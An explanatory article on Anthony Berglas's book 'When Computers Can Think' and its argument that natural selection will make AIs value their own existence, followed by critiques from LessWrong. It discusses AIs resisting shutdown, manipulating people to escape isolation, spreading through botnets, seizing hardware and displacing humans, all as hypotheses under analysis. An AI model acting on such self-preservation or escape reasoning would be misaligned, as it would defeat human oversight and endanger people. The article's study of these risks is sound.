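# Anthony Berglas's "When Computers Can Think" and its argument from natural selection

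## What is the book, and why does it expect machines that can think?

*When Computers Can Think: The Artificial Intelligence Singularity* is a 2015 book by Anthony Berglas about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do all the kinds of intellectual work people can. Berglas expects people to build such machines and expects the machines to be dangerous. His argument rests on natural selection, the process by which inherited variants that are better at surviving and copying themselves become more common. Natural selection shaped what humans want, and he thinks it will eventually shape what machines want too, whatever their designers intended. The "singularity" of the subtitle is the point at which a machine starts to improve its own intelligence and surpasses its makers.

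Berglas self-published *When Computers Can Think, the Artificial Intelligence Singularity* as an e-book on 28 February 2015. The 484-page paperback followed on 8 March through CreateSpace, which Amazon then owned. A few months earlier, he had posted long extracts from a late draft on LessWrong, an online forum where people had argued about the risks of AI for years, under the title *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* (2014). Those extracts give the fullest statement of his argument about motives, though the wording of the printed book may differ.

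### From an essay to a book

Berglas wrote two essays in 2008 that led up to the book. In *Why it is Important that Software Projects Fail* (2008), he looked at the history of bureaucracies such as the Australian Tax Office and concluded that software had not made them any more efficient since the 1950s. Each clerk worked faster, but the rules grew more complicated and cancelled out the gain. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008), he argued that a machine about as good at programming as people are could write a better version of itself, which could write a better one still, and that evolution gave no reason to expect the result to keep humans around. He revised this second essay until at least January 2012, the date of the ninth draft, which includes a notice sending readers to the book's website. Draft extracts from the book, dated 2014, repeat several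 of the essay's arguments almost word for word and refer back to its mock interview with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

The essay also proposed a remedy, which was to stop making faster computers. Berglas thought it hopeless to ban the software, since a small team of clever programmers anywhere could complete the last step in developing it. But a small team could not make the chips, which need very pure silicon, elaborate designs, precise machinery and a great deal of money. He compared chips to plutonium and enriched uranium. Anyone who has the fuel can build a crude atomic bomb fairly easily, and governments have kept the bomb from spreading further by controlling the fuel.

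Berglas recognized that the main difficulty was that existing computers, especially when linked together, might already be powerful enough for AI. So he ideally wanted governments to cut the power of new processors and destroy old ones. He thought a 10-megahertz processor with one megabyte of memory, roughly a desktop computer of 1990, would still run nearly every useful application except games with elaborate graphics. These measures would give researchers "a few decades or centuries" to look for an AI that is friendly to people, though Berglas doubted that they would find one. Because such a ban would apply to computing as a whole, it would be hard to evade but very expensive to adopt.

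Sometime after the 2012 draft, Berglas gave up the idea of restricting hardware. He told two researchers surveying such proposals that he no longer believed anyone could do it effectively, or prevent AGI by any other means.

Berglas would have returned ordinary home computers to their 1990 level, but two later proposals to restrict computing power would leave them alone. *Close the gates* (2023), an essay against building superhuman general-purpose AI, calls for a hard limit, with no set end date, on the total computation used to train any one neural network, and a second limit on how fast the network may run. A page of questions and answers headed *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* defends a ban on private ownership of more than about eight unmonitored H100s, a chip that AI companies use in their data centres. Nine of them would cost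 at least $270,000.

### What the book contains

According to the description by its publisher, Berglas himself, the book sets out technical and rhetorical arguments for and against the idea that computers will eventually think. It also discusses what it means to be intelligent and how little words such as "creative" and "self aware" help. In the essay, Berglas answers the objection that a machine would only simulate intelligence by arguing that nobody can name a measurable property that real intelligence has and simulated intelligence lacks. Some critics appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which he summarises as the claim that some truths have no proof, so no computer could know everything. He replies that people do not know everything either. This does not address the argument, made famous by the physicist Roger Penrose, that human mathematicians can see the truth of statements that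 a given formal system cannot prove. Answering that argument requires denying that they can do so reliably.

The second part, the largest, surveys existing AI techniques for the general reader. It covers logic, Bayesian expert systems (programs that weigh uncertain evidence by the rules of probability), vision, speech, robotics and computational neuroscience, the modelling of nerve cells and brains. The survey is meant to tie predictions about the future to machines that exist. A shorter survey in the 2008 essay gives typical examples. If either the butler or the widow is the murderer, and the widow has an alibi, a program that works by logic will conclude that the butler did it. But if the same program is told that all birds fly, it cannot allow for exceptions such as penguins. Storing the sentence "birds have feathers" doesn't teach a program what a feather is either, since the word could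 as well be "S-123". Berglas thinks a machine has to see and touch feathers to understand them, which is why vision and robotics matter so much to him.

Part III of the 2014 draft covers motives, including what would drive a machine, and compares animals whose different ways of life give them different moral values. After the survey, the description of the published book adds the medium-term effect on society of tools that are only partly intelligent, without giving this subject a part number. It promises "surprising results" from a historical review of existing technologies, and Berglas may have had his tax office in mind.

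### Why Berglas expects AGI

His first reason is that intelligence already exists. Unless something supernatural is involved, human thought comes from electrical and chemical processes in the brain, and a machine that reproduced those processes would think. He doubts that engineers will need to copy the brain, since there are probably many ways to build an intelligent machine. This argument establishes that AGI is possible but not how hard it is to build, so the essay adds two rough calculations.

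One of Berglas's arguments concerns computing power. A brain has about 100 billion neurons with perhaps 7,000 connections each, but a neuron fires only about 200 times a second, while a desktop computer performs several billion operations a second. Because the two are built so differently, Berglas compares them on a single task, understanding speech. He writes that ordinary computers could already do this almost as well as people, and that the brain regions responsible take up well over 0.01% of the brain's volume. If a desktop computer can match one ten-thousandth of a brain, he reasons, a machine ten thousand times faster should match the whole. The analysis is crude, as he says himself. The regions he counts include Wernicke's area, which deals with the meaning of words, whereas the speech programs of 2008 mostly turned sound into text.

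The other calculation concerns software. The human genome would fit on an audio CD, at about 700 megabytes. Berglas supposes that 1.5% of it encodes genes, that 10% of those have to do with intelligence, and that people and chimpanzees differ in 1% of them:

700 MB × 10% × 1.5% × 1% ≈ 0.01 MB

On this estimate, ten kilobytes of data separate an ape from a person. Berglas concludes that a few clever insights might solve the problem of AI quite suddenly, and that a machine cleverer than people might not be much harder to build than one that equals them. The figure is uncertain, because the 10% is a guess and he leaves out the DNA outside genes, where he puts the difference between the species at 5%. Including that DNA on the same assumptions gives about 3.4 megabytes, more than three hundred times as much. Even that is small compared with a modern operating system, so his main point, that the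 instructions for a brain that can learn are short, still holds. But short instructions can be very hard to find, and the estimate leaves out everything the brain later learns from the world.

Berglas also cites past progress and commercial demand. By the early 1970s programs could prove substantial theorems and diagnose bacterial infections about as well as people. In 2005 driverless cars crossed rough desert in a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, and two years later six vehicles navigated simulated city streets. Berglas thought that computers had managed without common sense for so long because their users supplied it. A robot that mows lawns, paints houses or lays bricks needs some of its own, and people would buy each improvement. According to the published book's description, intelligent machines will come as a succession of increasingly intelligent software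 tools that people use in the real world.

That sounds more gradual than the sudden breakthrough of the genome argument. The two accounts are consistent if the slow progress ends when a tool becomes good enough at programming to improve itself. The essay compares what follows to a nuclear chain reaction, and the 2014 draft still describes self-improvement as the probable way the first AGIs become truly powerful.

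Berglas gives no year for any of this in his essay. He wrote that human-level intelligence was still a long way off, but that the danger was urgent because hardware was within a few orders of magnitude of what such intelligence would need. He comes closest to a date when he remarks that AI means the death of his two young daughters, which implies that it will arrive within their lifetimes.

### How the expectation has fared

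A little over a decade after publication, the book's forecast looks good in outline but poor on technique. The most capable AI systems of late 2026 are commercial products, and their makers replace them every few months with better ones, much as Berglas expected. They are large language models, which are neural networks (webs of simple computing units) that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word and are then trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The book could not cover them because the transformer, the network design they use, dates from 2017.

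In the essay, Berglas wrote that neural networks had an "uncanny ability" to find patterns in noisy data but were probably of limited use for higher-level reasoning. He expected AGI to come from a mixture of logic, Bayesian networks, decision trees and a few neural networks. He called this mixture an *eierlegende Wollmilchsau*, German for an imaginary pig that lays eggs and gives wool and milk. His doubt about reasoning has not held up. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, thought the solution worthy of "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary volume of perfect proofs. No system yet meets the full definition of AGI, but people now disagree mostly about how soon one will.

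Berglas also misjudged what was scarce, believing that hardware was nearly sufficient and that people did not know how to write the program. The programs that train language models are fairly short, which fits his genome argument, but running them takes huge numbers of specialised chips. The limit on hardware that he proposed would therefore constrain today's AI more than the kind he imagined. Advocates of the newer limits warn that this may not last, since later methods could need far less computing power.

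### The terms of the argument

What such a machine would want is a separate question, and Berglas's answer depends on a few ideas from biology and the literature on AI risk.

Natural selection needs three conditions, usually credited to the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, they must pass their variations on to their offspring or copies, and some variants must leave more copies than others because of how they differ. The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, calls these the bare minimum. They don't require genes or living things. Software meets them if several versions of a program circulate, each copy keeps the features of its original, and users copy some versions more than others because of those features.

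A final goal, which Berglas calls a "super goal", is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. For example, a machine whose final goal is to play great chess has staying in operation as an instrumental goal, because it can't play otherwise. Berglas's draft lists five instrumental goals that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom expect of almost any AGI: to preserve itself, to think better, to be creative, to acquire resources, and to keep its final goal unchanged as its mind grows.

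Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) distinguishes this from a strong version, which adds that a superintelligence with a bizarre goal would be no harder to build than any other. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips. Without any ill will, it would turn everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them, because it needs material and needs to avoid being switched off. By the same reasoning, a machine that began with a goal in keeping with human interests would have no reason to change it, and would use its growing intelligence to serve people better.

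Berglas rejects both the nightmare and the hope, at least as lasting outcomes, because he holds that every agent's only final goal is to exist.

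## Why does Berglas think natural selection will decide what AIs want?

Berglas's case for this "existence goal" starts with ordinary software and the money that keeps it going. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* contains two versions of it, a short argument that he wrote for LessWrong and the longer extracts from his draft. He advertised *When Computers Can Think, the Artificial Intelligence Singularity* as differing from other recent books in its strong focus on natural selection, so the theme remained central in print. Put in order, the argument has six steps:

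1. Programs already compete to survive. They are expensive to build, and there are always more possible applications than money to develop them. A program that attracts funding gains momentum and attracts more, while others fade away.
2. While people do the choosing, a program lasts if it has qualities that persuade them to keep it. Being useful is one such quality. Berglas compares programs to domestic animals: a horse should be fast and a pig should be fat.
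3. As programs become more intelligent, they start to influence the choice. They may help convince people that they deserve more development. A program that can rewrite itself also benefits from extra hardware, because the more it has, the faster it can become more intelligent.
4. At some point people lose control. Pleasing them no longer helps a program survive, and the programs best at getting and holding hardware end up running on most of it.
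5. Any effort that does not help an AI survive is now a handicap. If an accident frees one AI from such a burden, it gains on the rest.
6. In the long run, the only AIs left are those whose goals all help them to go on existing.

The process begins as artificial selection, in which people choose which variants to keep and copy, and becomes natural selection when people lose control. Berglas assumes this loss of control in the post and the draft extracts, but he had argued for it in his 2008 essay. Nobody can switch off a computer that belongs to another company or government. An AI could also spread through a botnet, a network of other people's computers that criminals have taken over, and even unintelligent botnets are very hard to eliminate. If the first developers locked their AI in a room with no internet connection, he expected it to become good enough at manipulating people to get out.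 If it didn't, he expected a less disciplined team to soon build one that did. This last reason is the strongest because it requires only one careless team, but it assumes that the careful teams could not use their own AIs to contain the escaped one.

### Existence as the only final goal

Omohundro and Bostrom also expect AIs to protect themselves, but for a different reason. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a chess robot that tries to stay on so that it can keep playing. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes the mechanism in more detail. The robot's utility function, a rule for scoring possible futures, gives high scores to futures with many wins against good players. A future in which someone has unplugged the robot scores very low, so if the robot chooses the action with the highest expected score, it will try to prevent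 the unplugging, even though nobody told it to.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) extends this reasoning to almost any final goal and calls it "instrumental convergence". Even an AI designed to place no value on its own survival for its own sake would, under a wide range of conditions, protect itself in order to achieve its other goals. Bostrom considers keeping its final goals even more fundamental for an AI than surviving. Software can copy itself exactly, so an AI need not care much about any particular copy as long as something with the same goals continues to exist.

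Berglas used to hold a similar view. In the mock interview in his 2008 essay, HAL calls staying alive "a mandatory precondition" for achieving any other goal. But Berglas already complained in a note in the essay's bibliography that Omohundro derived goals from economics, even though evolution drives economic behaviour. By 2014 Berglas argued instead that an agent's other goals exist to serve its survival.

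His first example is an apple tree. Its goal, he writes, is for its genes to exist, not to make apples. Juicy apples are a clever way of getting people to look after the tree. He treats Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, in the same way. Its developers would have turned it off if it had played badly, so in his account it plays chess in order to stay on. This reverses Omohundro's example, in which a robot stays on in order to play chess. Deep Blue is an awkward example because IBM retired it soon after its victory, so playing well had kept it going only while IBM had a use for it.

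Berglas uses "goal" loosely in these examples. He says that the AI need not consciously choose to survive, just as the tree did not choose to make juicy apples. For Bostrom, a final goal guides an agent's decisions. An apple tree makes no decisions, and its "goal" is the effect for which natural selection has preserved its features. Everything alive may have the goal of existing in that sense, but this is little help in predicting what a particular AI will do tomorrow. Berglas also allows for goals that do not serve existence, which he calls "suboptimal divergences" that natural selection will probably correct in the end. That makes his claim hard to refute by example, since he can treat any counterexample as a divergence that selection has yet to correct.

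The claim is more useful when applied to the long run. If AIs compete for long enough, those whose decisions actually help them survive will replace the others. Berglas disagrees with Bostrom about this future. Bostrom would expect an alien to care about food, injury and reproduction because it had evolved, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Berglas thinks a machine's origin stops mattering once it has competitors. He compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point. With skill it may stay up for a long time, but eventually a puff of wind or a slight vibration will knock it over, and it will never stand up again by itself. The comparison works only if nothing holds the pencil up, but an AI that worked to keep its final goal unchanged would be holding it up.

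### The paperclip maker that loses its goal

Berglas imagines several superintelligent AIs that all make paperclips. Through a random event or a programming error, one of them loses this goal and is left with only the goal of existing. It no longer uses resources to make paperclips, so over time it becomes much better at existing than the others. Eventually it displaces them and is the only AI, until it breaks up into several that compete with one another. Berglas calls this the evolutionary principle of "use it or lose it", which is also why fish in dark caves, for instance, have lost their sight.

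He gives no figures. As an illustration, which is not his, suppose that 1,000 AIs start with equal resources and that 999 of them make paperclips. The one that has lost the goal increases its resources by 10% in each period. The others spend part of theirs on paperclips and grow by 9%. The single AI has as much as the other 999 combined after *n* periods, where

(1.10 / 1.09)^*n* = 999, so *n* ≈ 756.

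If making paperclips uses more of the others' resources, so that they grow by only 5% per period, it takes about 148 periods. Berglas expects AGIs to improve themselves over hours. The 756 periods would last about a month if each is an hour, and seven and a half centuries if each is a year.

The calculation assumes that nobody polices the AIs. When the others grow by 9%, the single AI has less than 1% of all resources for about the first 250 periods, and its rivals could easily destroy it if they noticed what had happened. Berglas also assumes that each new copy or version of the AI still lacks the paperclip goal, since otherwise the advantage would be lost. His argument therefore works only if errors are common enough to remove the goal once, but rare enough not to give the winner another goal that uses up resources later.

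Another assumption is that all the AIs depend on the same scarce resources. If resources were unlimited, the paperclip makers' share of the total would shrink, but they would still grow. At 9% a period, each would have about 10^28 times its original resources by the time the single AI caught up with them. They disappear only if resources are so limited that one AI can gain them only when another loses them.

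The difference in growth rates may not last, either. A paperclip maker that planned ahead could put off making paperclips and use all its resources for growth until it was secure. It would then grow as fast as its rival, which would never catch up. *Paperclips Can't Fight Back*, an essay posted on LessWrong, gives a related reason to expect this. Paperclips can do almost nothing about an unexpected threat, so a competent paperclip maximiser would devote a lot of its resources to flexible intelligence to protect them. But if it ever wants its paperclips, it must eventually divert resources from growth to making them, and if it still has competitors then, Berglas's argument applies again.

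### How an AGI would differ from an animal

Natural selection produces different motives in creatures that live differently, so Berglas asks how an AGI would live. It would have no fixed body and could move from computer to computer or run on several at once. To show how strange this is, he imagines a teleporter that scans a passenger, sends the information to a printer that builds an exact copy at the destination, and then kills the original. Most people would hesitate to walk into the scanner, but an AGI would routinely travel this way, much as software already does when people download it from the other side of the world.

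An AI would not grow old either. Its hardware would fail or become obsolete, but its software could run on other computers, and it would die only if none ran it any more. People have families and go through stages of life largely because they die.

An AGI would also consist of exchangeable components. When a better theorem prover (a program that finds mathematical proofs) becomes available, an application switches to it and the old one "dies", whether a person or the application itself makes the change. Berglas compares these components to genes. Following Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, he says genes are what really compete for long-term survival. But an AGI could swap components deliberately and within minutes, while an animal's genes come together only once, at the start of its life, and compete over millennia.

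Finally, an AGI would keep rewriting its own mind. Berglas considers the objection that this would be a kind of suicide, since each new version replaces the last. He answers that some animals, such as the giant Pacific octopus, die soon after reproducing, and natural selection has preserved this trait. An AGI that improved itself would soon become more intelligent than one that refused to, and would displace it.

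It may not be possible to count AGIs. Berglas imagines three of them, Alice, Bob and Carol, each on its own computer. Alice expands onto a fourth, and Bob and Carol share a fifth. Bob then develops a better logic component and gives it to the others, while Alice and Carol contribute new components for learning and planning. As they exchange more, they become more alike, until they are essentially one AGI running on five computers.

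But suppose Alice develops a component for game theory, the mathematics of strategy, and keeps it to herself to dominate the others. Bob and Carol respond by withholding their own new components from her. If Alice loses, they extract her game theory component, add it to themselves, and then take over her hardware. One of the computers then becomes isolated for a while and develops separately into Dave, who may later partly merge with Bob and Carol. Berglas compares this to bacteria, which pass one another small pieces of DNA called plasmids. Antibiotic resistance can spread this way, even between species.

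Two years earlier, Bostrom had described something very similar. He suggested that a population of AIs that swapped memories and skills might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. But he thought final goals might be the best way to tell agents apart in such a soup, so an agent's survival would partly mean the survival of its goals. Berglas thinks the components survive instead, which causes a difficulty for his argument. A theorem prover lasts because it proves theorems well for the AGI that uses it, just as a fat pig lasts because it suits the farmer. Competition among components would therefore make an AGI more capable, but would not by itself change what the AGI as a whole is trying to do. For that to change, the components that set its goals would have to compete too, and some would have to spread because they promoted themselves rather than because they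 served the AGI's existing goals.

### Love, altruism and cooperation

Berglas also explains human morality by natural selection. People survive better in tribes, and tribes work better when their members follow certain rules. People who behave badly become unpopular, lose the help of others and are less likely to have grandchildren. Believing that right and wrong are real also helps, because it makes people more likely to obey the rules. For example, few people who saw an old lady leave a social security office with her pension would think of killing her for the money, even if they were sure they could get away with it. Berglas jokes that people with weak moral values either are severely punished or become corporate executives, conceding that people sometimes benefit from breaking the rules.

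An AGI would not have had this history. Since it would not die of old age, it would not need children to replace it, and so would not need to love them. It would also have no parents, and no mate with whom to raise a family. Berglas concludes that it would never need to feel what he considers the three strongest kinds of human love, for children, spouse and parents. In his advertisement for the published book, he writes that thinking computers "would not need children".

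Berglas finds little reason to expect altruism from an AGI either. He thinks human altruism comes from giving to children, family and tribe, and from a wish to be liked. People are born with these instincts and do not fully understand them. An AGI would have helped to program its own mind, so he supposes that it would understand its motives and do whatever it thought best for its survival.

Cooperation is different because it can be worthwhile. People cooperate because each can do only so much, whereas an AGI that needed more capacity could run its own mind on a rival's hardware. If several AGIs remained distinct, Berglas expects that they would cooperate when it benefited them and would value a reputation for honesty as much as people do. They would weigh the advantages and disadvantages each time instead of simply "doing the right thing", and each would know that the others were doing the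 same. His own story suggests that cooperation could matter a good deal, since Bob and Carol are on the same side when Alice loses.

These inferences show that an AGI would lack the causes that gave people love and altruism, but other causes might produce something similar. People could build kindness into a machine, or keep choosing the machines that treated them kindly. Berglas allows that making people happy could help software survive while people really control it. He does not expect this to last once they lose control, so his view of an AGI's character depends on the displacement argument as much as on the AGI's lack of a family.

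### From competition among AIs to danger for people

So far the losers in this competition are other AIs, and in the 2014 extracts Berglas says little about why people would lose too. He writes that AGIs would probably have "an insatiable appetite for computing resources" and that there is no reason to expect them to share human morality in the longer term. He also argues that if just one of several AIs wanted to dominate the world and was able to, it would. He recognises that this is nearly a tautology, and it gives no reason to think that any AI will have both the wish and the ability.

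In his 2008 essay, Berglas argues that people use valuable resources and could threaten the AI by destroying the planet. He allows that a few people might survive in isolated places, but asks why an AI that was optimising itself would waste even 1% of the world's resources on them. He adds that evolution has left no room on Earth for any other human-like species, all of which are extinct. He expects people to give AIs the wish to dominate, because politicians, companies and nations will want AIs that beat their rivals. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) also gives this kind of rivalry a central role.

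The point about human rivalry is well supported, since people already use software to compete. The claim about resources is mostly an assumption. Competition is fiercest between creatures that need the same things, which may be why the other human-like species disappeared while rats and crows did not. AIs would compete with one another for computers, which people do not need to survive. AIs would endanger people only if they wanted so much land, energy and material that too little remained, or if they regarded people as a threat worth removing. Berglas takes for granted that one of these would happen, and that no powerful AI would defend people against the rest.

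Bostrom's paperclip maximiser argument points to a similar danger and, as Boudry notes, applies even to AIs that have never undergone natural selection. Berglas adds a reason to worry about an AI that starts with a good goal. If it sets resources aside for people, it can put a smaller share into growth than a rival that sets aside less. The disadvantage might be small, however. In the earlier illustration, AIs that kept 1% of their resources for people would grow by 9.9% a period instead of 10%, and a single rival that kept nothing for them would need about 7,600 periods to match 999 such AIs.

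## How was the argument received, and do the objections succeed?

*When Computers Can Think* seems to have attracted little notice. There are no known press reviews, interviews or scholarly citations of it, though some may exist. The e-book's Barnes & Noble listing shows no customer reviews. The fullest response to Berglas's argument is the 2014 LessWrong discussion of *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*.

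Most LessWrong users who voted on the post voted against it. On 15 October its score (upvotes minus downvotes) was −13, with 24% of votes positive, and a commenter calculated from this that 6 people had voted for it and 19 against. Berglas protested that he had to go back more than 100 posts to find another voted down so strongly, and he asked those who had voted it down to explain why.

One LessWrong commenter called the post "really long and full of unsupported statements" and said it missed the point of what it opposed. Another thought Berglas should have linked to the book extracts instead of pasting them below his short argument. A third wrote that LessWrong readers vote down bad reasoning even when someone could argue well for the same position. One commenter suspected that readers took the post as an attack on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose ideas about AI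 risk were influential on the forum. Others answered that the site's most popular post was itself a critique of MIRI, but someone replied that its author, Holden Karnofsky, was already well known.

Twenty-five votes are weak evidence about whether an argument is right. Several commenters who saw faults in the post thought its main point was sound, and some of them defended that point more carefully than Berglas had.

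### Would an AI guard its goals?

One commenter raised the most serious objection, which is that a paperclip maximiser would want to prevent value drift (gradual or accidental change in its final goals), because a version of itself that no longer cared about paperclips would make fewer of them. It would therefore spend resources on protecting its goal and destroy AIs with competing goals while they were still weak.

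A sympathetic reader replied that an AI would not protect its goals automatically. It would first have to understand that it is a particular program running on a particular computer, and that altering the program could alter its goals. Nobody had fully solved how to build an agent that reasons about itself this way, and a program might start improving itself without having solved it. Another commenter pointed out that an AI redesigning itself has to predict the behaviour of a successor more complex than it is, so it may fail to keep its goals even if it wants to.

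Some readers went further and argued that an AI *should* let its values drift, because it would have to adapt to new rivals. This argument is less convincing. As one critic replied, a paperclip maximiser that saw an advantage in behaving like a more adaptable agent could do so without changing its goal.

So the dispute is largely about how often protection fails. Nobody in the thread gave figures, but an invented example shows which ones matter:

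expected escapes = number of copies × chance of a goal-changing error × chance of escaping detection

If there are a billion copies of an AI, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error, and checks miss one faulty copy in a thousand, the expected number of undetected faulty copies is one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one going undetected is about 63%. If the checks miss only one faulty copy in a million, the expected number falls to 0.001. Any of these figures could be wrong by a factor of thousands, so the argument cannot be settled without knowing how the AIs work.

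An AI that only copies itself can probably preserve its goal, since a computer can compare every copy with the original bit by bit. Redesign is harder to check because the new version is supposed to be different. If a paperclip-making AI redesigned itself a thousand times, with a 1% chance each time of altering its goal and a 10% chance of missing the alteration, it would miss one on average. But if it then replaced all its copies with the altered version, no paperclip makers would be left to compete with that version. The goal would have changed by accident rather than through selection, and the new goal could be anything.

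An AI that escapes detection at first must also stay hidden while it grows. In the earlier paperclip-maker illustration, the AI that had lost its goal held less than 1% of all resources for about 250 periods. If the others had a 1% chance of noticing and destroying it in each period, it would have an 8% chance of surviving that long.

One commenter explained that a paperclip maker could keep pace with such a rival by putting off its paperclips, if it were patient enough compared with the rival. If the paperclip maker values one paperclip today as much as two in a hundred years, while its rival values a 25% chance of ultimate power today as much as a 50% chance tomorrow, the paperclip maker is far more patient and will tend to win. But the two would compete on equal terms only if they arose at almost the same time. An AI with a head start would try to stop others from arising.

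A head start protects bad goals as well as good ones. The same commenter thought that an AI friendly to people would take longer to build than an unfriendly one, and that a lead of a few days might be enough for the unfriendly one to win. Goal protection is therefore a strong objection to Berglas's claim that AIs will lose their original goals, but it doesn't show that AI will be safe.

### Selection takes time

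Another commenter suggested that an AI that had crossed the universe to reach us would presumably have faced some kind of evolutionary pressure on the way. A newly built AI would have faced none, and if people had built it carelessly, it might do almost anything. Boudry describes a more optimistic version of this contrast, from a 2019 article by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun. They argued that evolved intelligence from a distant galaxy might threaten people, but that machines designed by people would have no reason to develop a drive for dominance.

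However, natural selection depends on the number of generations, and software can go through many in a short time. One commenter compared software to bacteria, which have evolved resistance to antibiotics in less than a tenth of the time the drugs would need to have much effect on human genes. An AI could send out slightly different copies of itself, or test variants in a simulation and release the most successful.

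An AI that tests its variants and chooses among them will, like a breeder, choose those that serve its present goals. Natural selection in Berglas's sense acts only on copies that have escaped such control. Faster generations would give copies more opportunities to escape, but would also let the AI correct mistakes faster.

One objection is that people choose among AIs before any competition between the AIs begins. A critic noted that people were already picking artificial assistants that seemed friendly, and Berglas's own account starts with people deciding which programs to fund. Boudry agrees that selection guided by people need not favour selfish machines, though he warns of what could happen if AIs went feral. The objection shows that designers' choices come first. Those choices could matter for much longer than Berglas allows if they determine whether the first powerful AIs let any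 competition begin.

### Can a single AI avoid competition?

Berglas accepts in his draft that natural selection would no longer apply to a single AGI without rivals, but he doubts that such a state could last. He argues that the AGI would run on many computers, with processes working somewhat independently, and that any part that began to improve itself would come to dominate the rest. In the comments he added that people have competing thoughts too, and that the AI would eventually consist of "the components that are best at promoting themselves".

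One reader offered Berglas some support from physics. A signal takes longer to travel around the world than to travel a metre, so an AGI that spread across the world might need copies of itself in different cities, and these could be something like children. The point would be stronger for an AGI spread among the stars, because messages between its parts would take years.

But parts can act separately without having different goals, as Berglas's theorem provers do. The trillions of cells in a human body divide and mutate throughout its life, yet nearly all of them work for the body, partly because they share its genes and partly because it destroys many of those that go wrong. Cancer shows that this defence can fail. A tumour normally dies with the patient, whereas a rogue component in an AI might take over the computers and keep running. However, an AI could compare its parts with a master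 copy, which a body cannot do.

Berglas has therefore described how a single AI might break up, but not shown that it would. His case depends on the same unknown figures as before, this time for the AI's components rather than its copies.

### Human aims that do not serve survival

One commenter objected that natural selection made human beings, yet it isn't hard to find things they want that don't help them survive or reproduce. Berglas replied, "I challenge you to find one", and explained dancing as a way to attract a mate and helpfulness as a way to keep one's place in the tribe. The critics then offered suicide, celibacy and dying for strangers. Berglas conceded that these were good counterexamples, but said that such behaviour was rare. He found art a bit harder to explain, and suggested that it was related to creativity, which does help people survive.

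Readers discussed homosexuality in more depth. One cited research by Ciani, Iemmola and Blecher, who found that gay and bisexual men's female relatives on their mothers' side had more children. A gene that makes women more fertile and some men homosexual can spread even though those men have fewer children. Another reader compared it to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which causes disease in people with two copies but protects those with one against malaria. Natural selection can explain why such genes persist, but it does not follow that the people who carry them want to spread them.

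In *Can Friendly AI Evolve*, Jurvetson posted a comment on behalf of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that makes this point more generally. Natural selection has a single criterion, genetic fitness, but it has given people hundreds of psychological drives, none of which exactly matches that criterion. People have no concept of genetic fitness until they study biology. Yudkowsky took this as a reason to think that nobody could produce a friendly AI by evolution. It is equally a problem for Berglas, because AIs that had competed for a long time might also want many things that had merely correlated with survival.

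Berglas's best answer is that useless aims use up resources and will disappear in time. That may be true of aims that use a lot, but one that uses very little could last almost indefinitely. The human examples refute his claim that existence is the only final goal of every agent. He can still make the weaker claim that competition tends to remove whatever seriously interferes with survival.

Berglas could still save the stronger claim by defining "survival" more broadly. A commenter observed that one person hopes to live on through children, another seeks eternal life through celibacy and good works, and a third fills a bunker with guns and food. A billionaire who has lost all but his last million may kill himself, although the million would feed him for life. If all of these people are pursuing survival as they understand it, we can't tell from an AI's desire to survive whether it will help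 people or kill them. Berglas himself remarked in the thread that a weakness of evolutionary thinking is that "it can explain just about anything".

### Lasting is not the same as wanting to last

Another reader asked, "Is it a rock's goal to exist?" Rocks last a very long time. Berglas answered that a rock is passive, whereas a worm produces worms like itself, so existing is the goal of the worm's genes. Volcanoes don't count either, because they don't produce other volcanoes in that way. The equivalent for an AI would be to keep running on hardware and pass its intelligence on to later versions.

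This is a reasonable way to pick out the things on which natural selection can act, but it doesn't establish what goals they have. One critic noted that designers could give an AI the goal of completing a task and then shutting down. If it did the task well, people would restart it whenever they needed it, and the program might remain in use for decades even though every running copy aimed to stop. The program would last because it was useful, but its goal would explain what it did on each run. Berglas confuses the reason a program lasts with the program's goal when he says that Deep Blue played chess in order to exist.

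Berglas's longest exchange was with a critic who argued that his premises supported only the much weaker conclusion that, given plenty of time and no other interference, natural selection would lead artificial agents to value at least survival, and possibly other things. Berglas replied that if there are several AIs and their goals are at all unstable, the AIs that exist will be those with the goals best suited to existing. "That much is a tautology", he wrote. He added that it was unclear what those goals would be, and that they might include being friendly to other AIs.

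The claim is a tautology only if the goals "best suited to existing" are defined as whatever goals the survivors have. Then it is certainly true but predicts nothing. If the phrase means goals that someone could identify beforehand, such as seizing as much hardware as possible, the claim makes a prediction that could be false, because an AI with less suitable goals might win by starting earlier or being lucky. A commenter reminded Berglas that chance matters in biology too, since a gene can spread through a whole population without giving any advantage. His warning about AI depends on the predictive version of the claim, which needs evidence.

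### What happens to the orthogonality thesis

In the same reply, Berglas wrote that the orthogonality thesis is "obviously sound for an instant" and that the real question is whether goals are stable. This concedes most of Bostrom's thesis, which is only about which minds are possible. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser that lost to its rivals after a thousand years would still have been a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips. Berglas's own account of displacement begins with several such maximisers, so it could not start if the thesis were false.

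The most familiar reason for rejecting the thesis is the hope that a very intelligent machine would discover what is right and act on it. Berglas doesn't rely on that reason either, since he traces moral values to evolution and thinks none of them is objective. A critic replied that the origin of people's moral instincts doesn't settle whether any moral beliefs are true. That is correct, but the argument about AI doesn't depend on whether there are moral truths. Even if there are, an AI that ignored them might outlast one that didn't.

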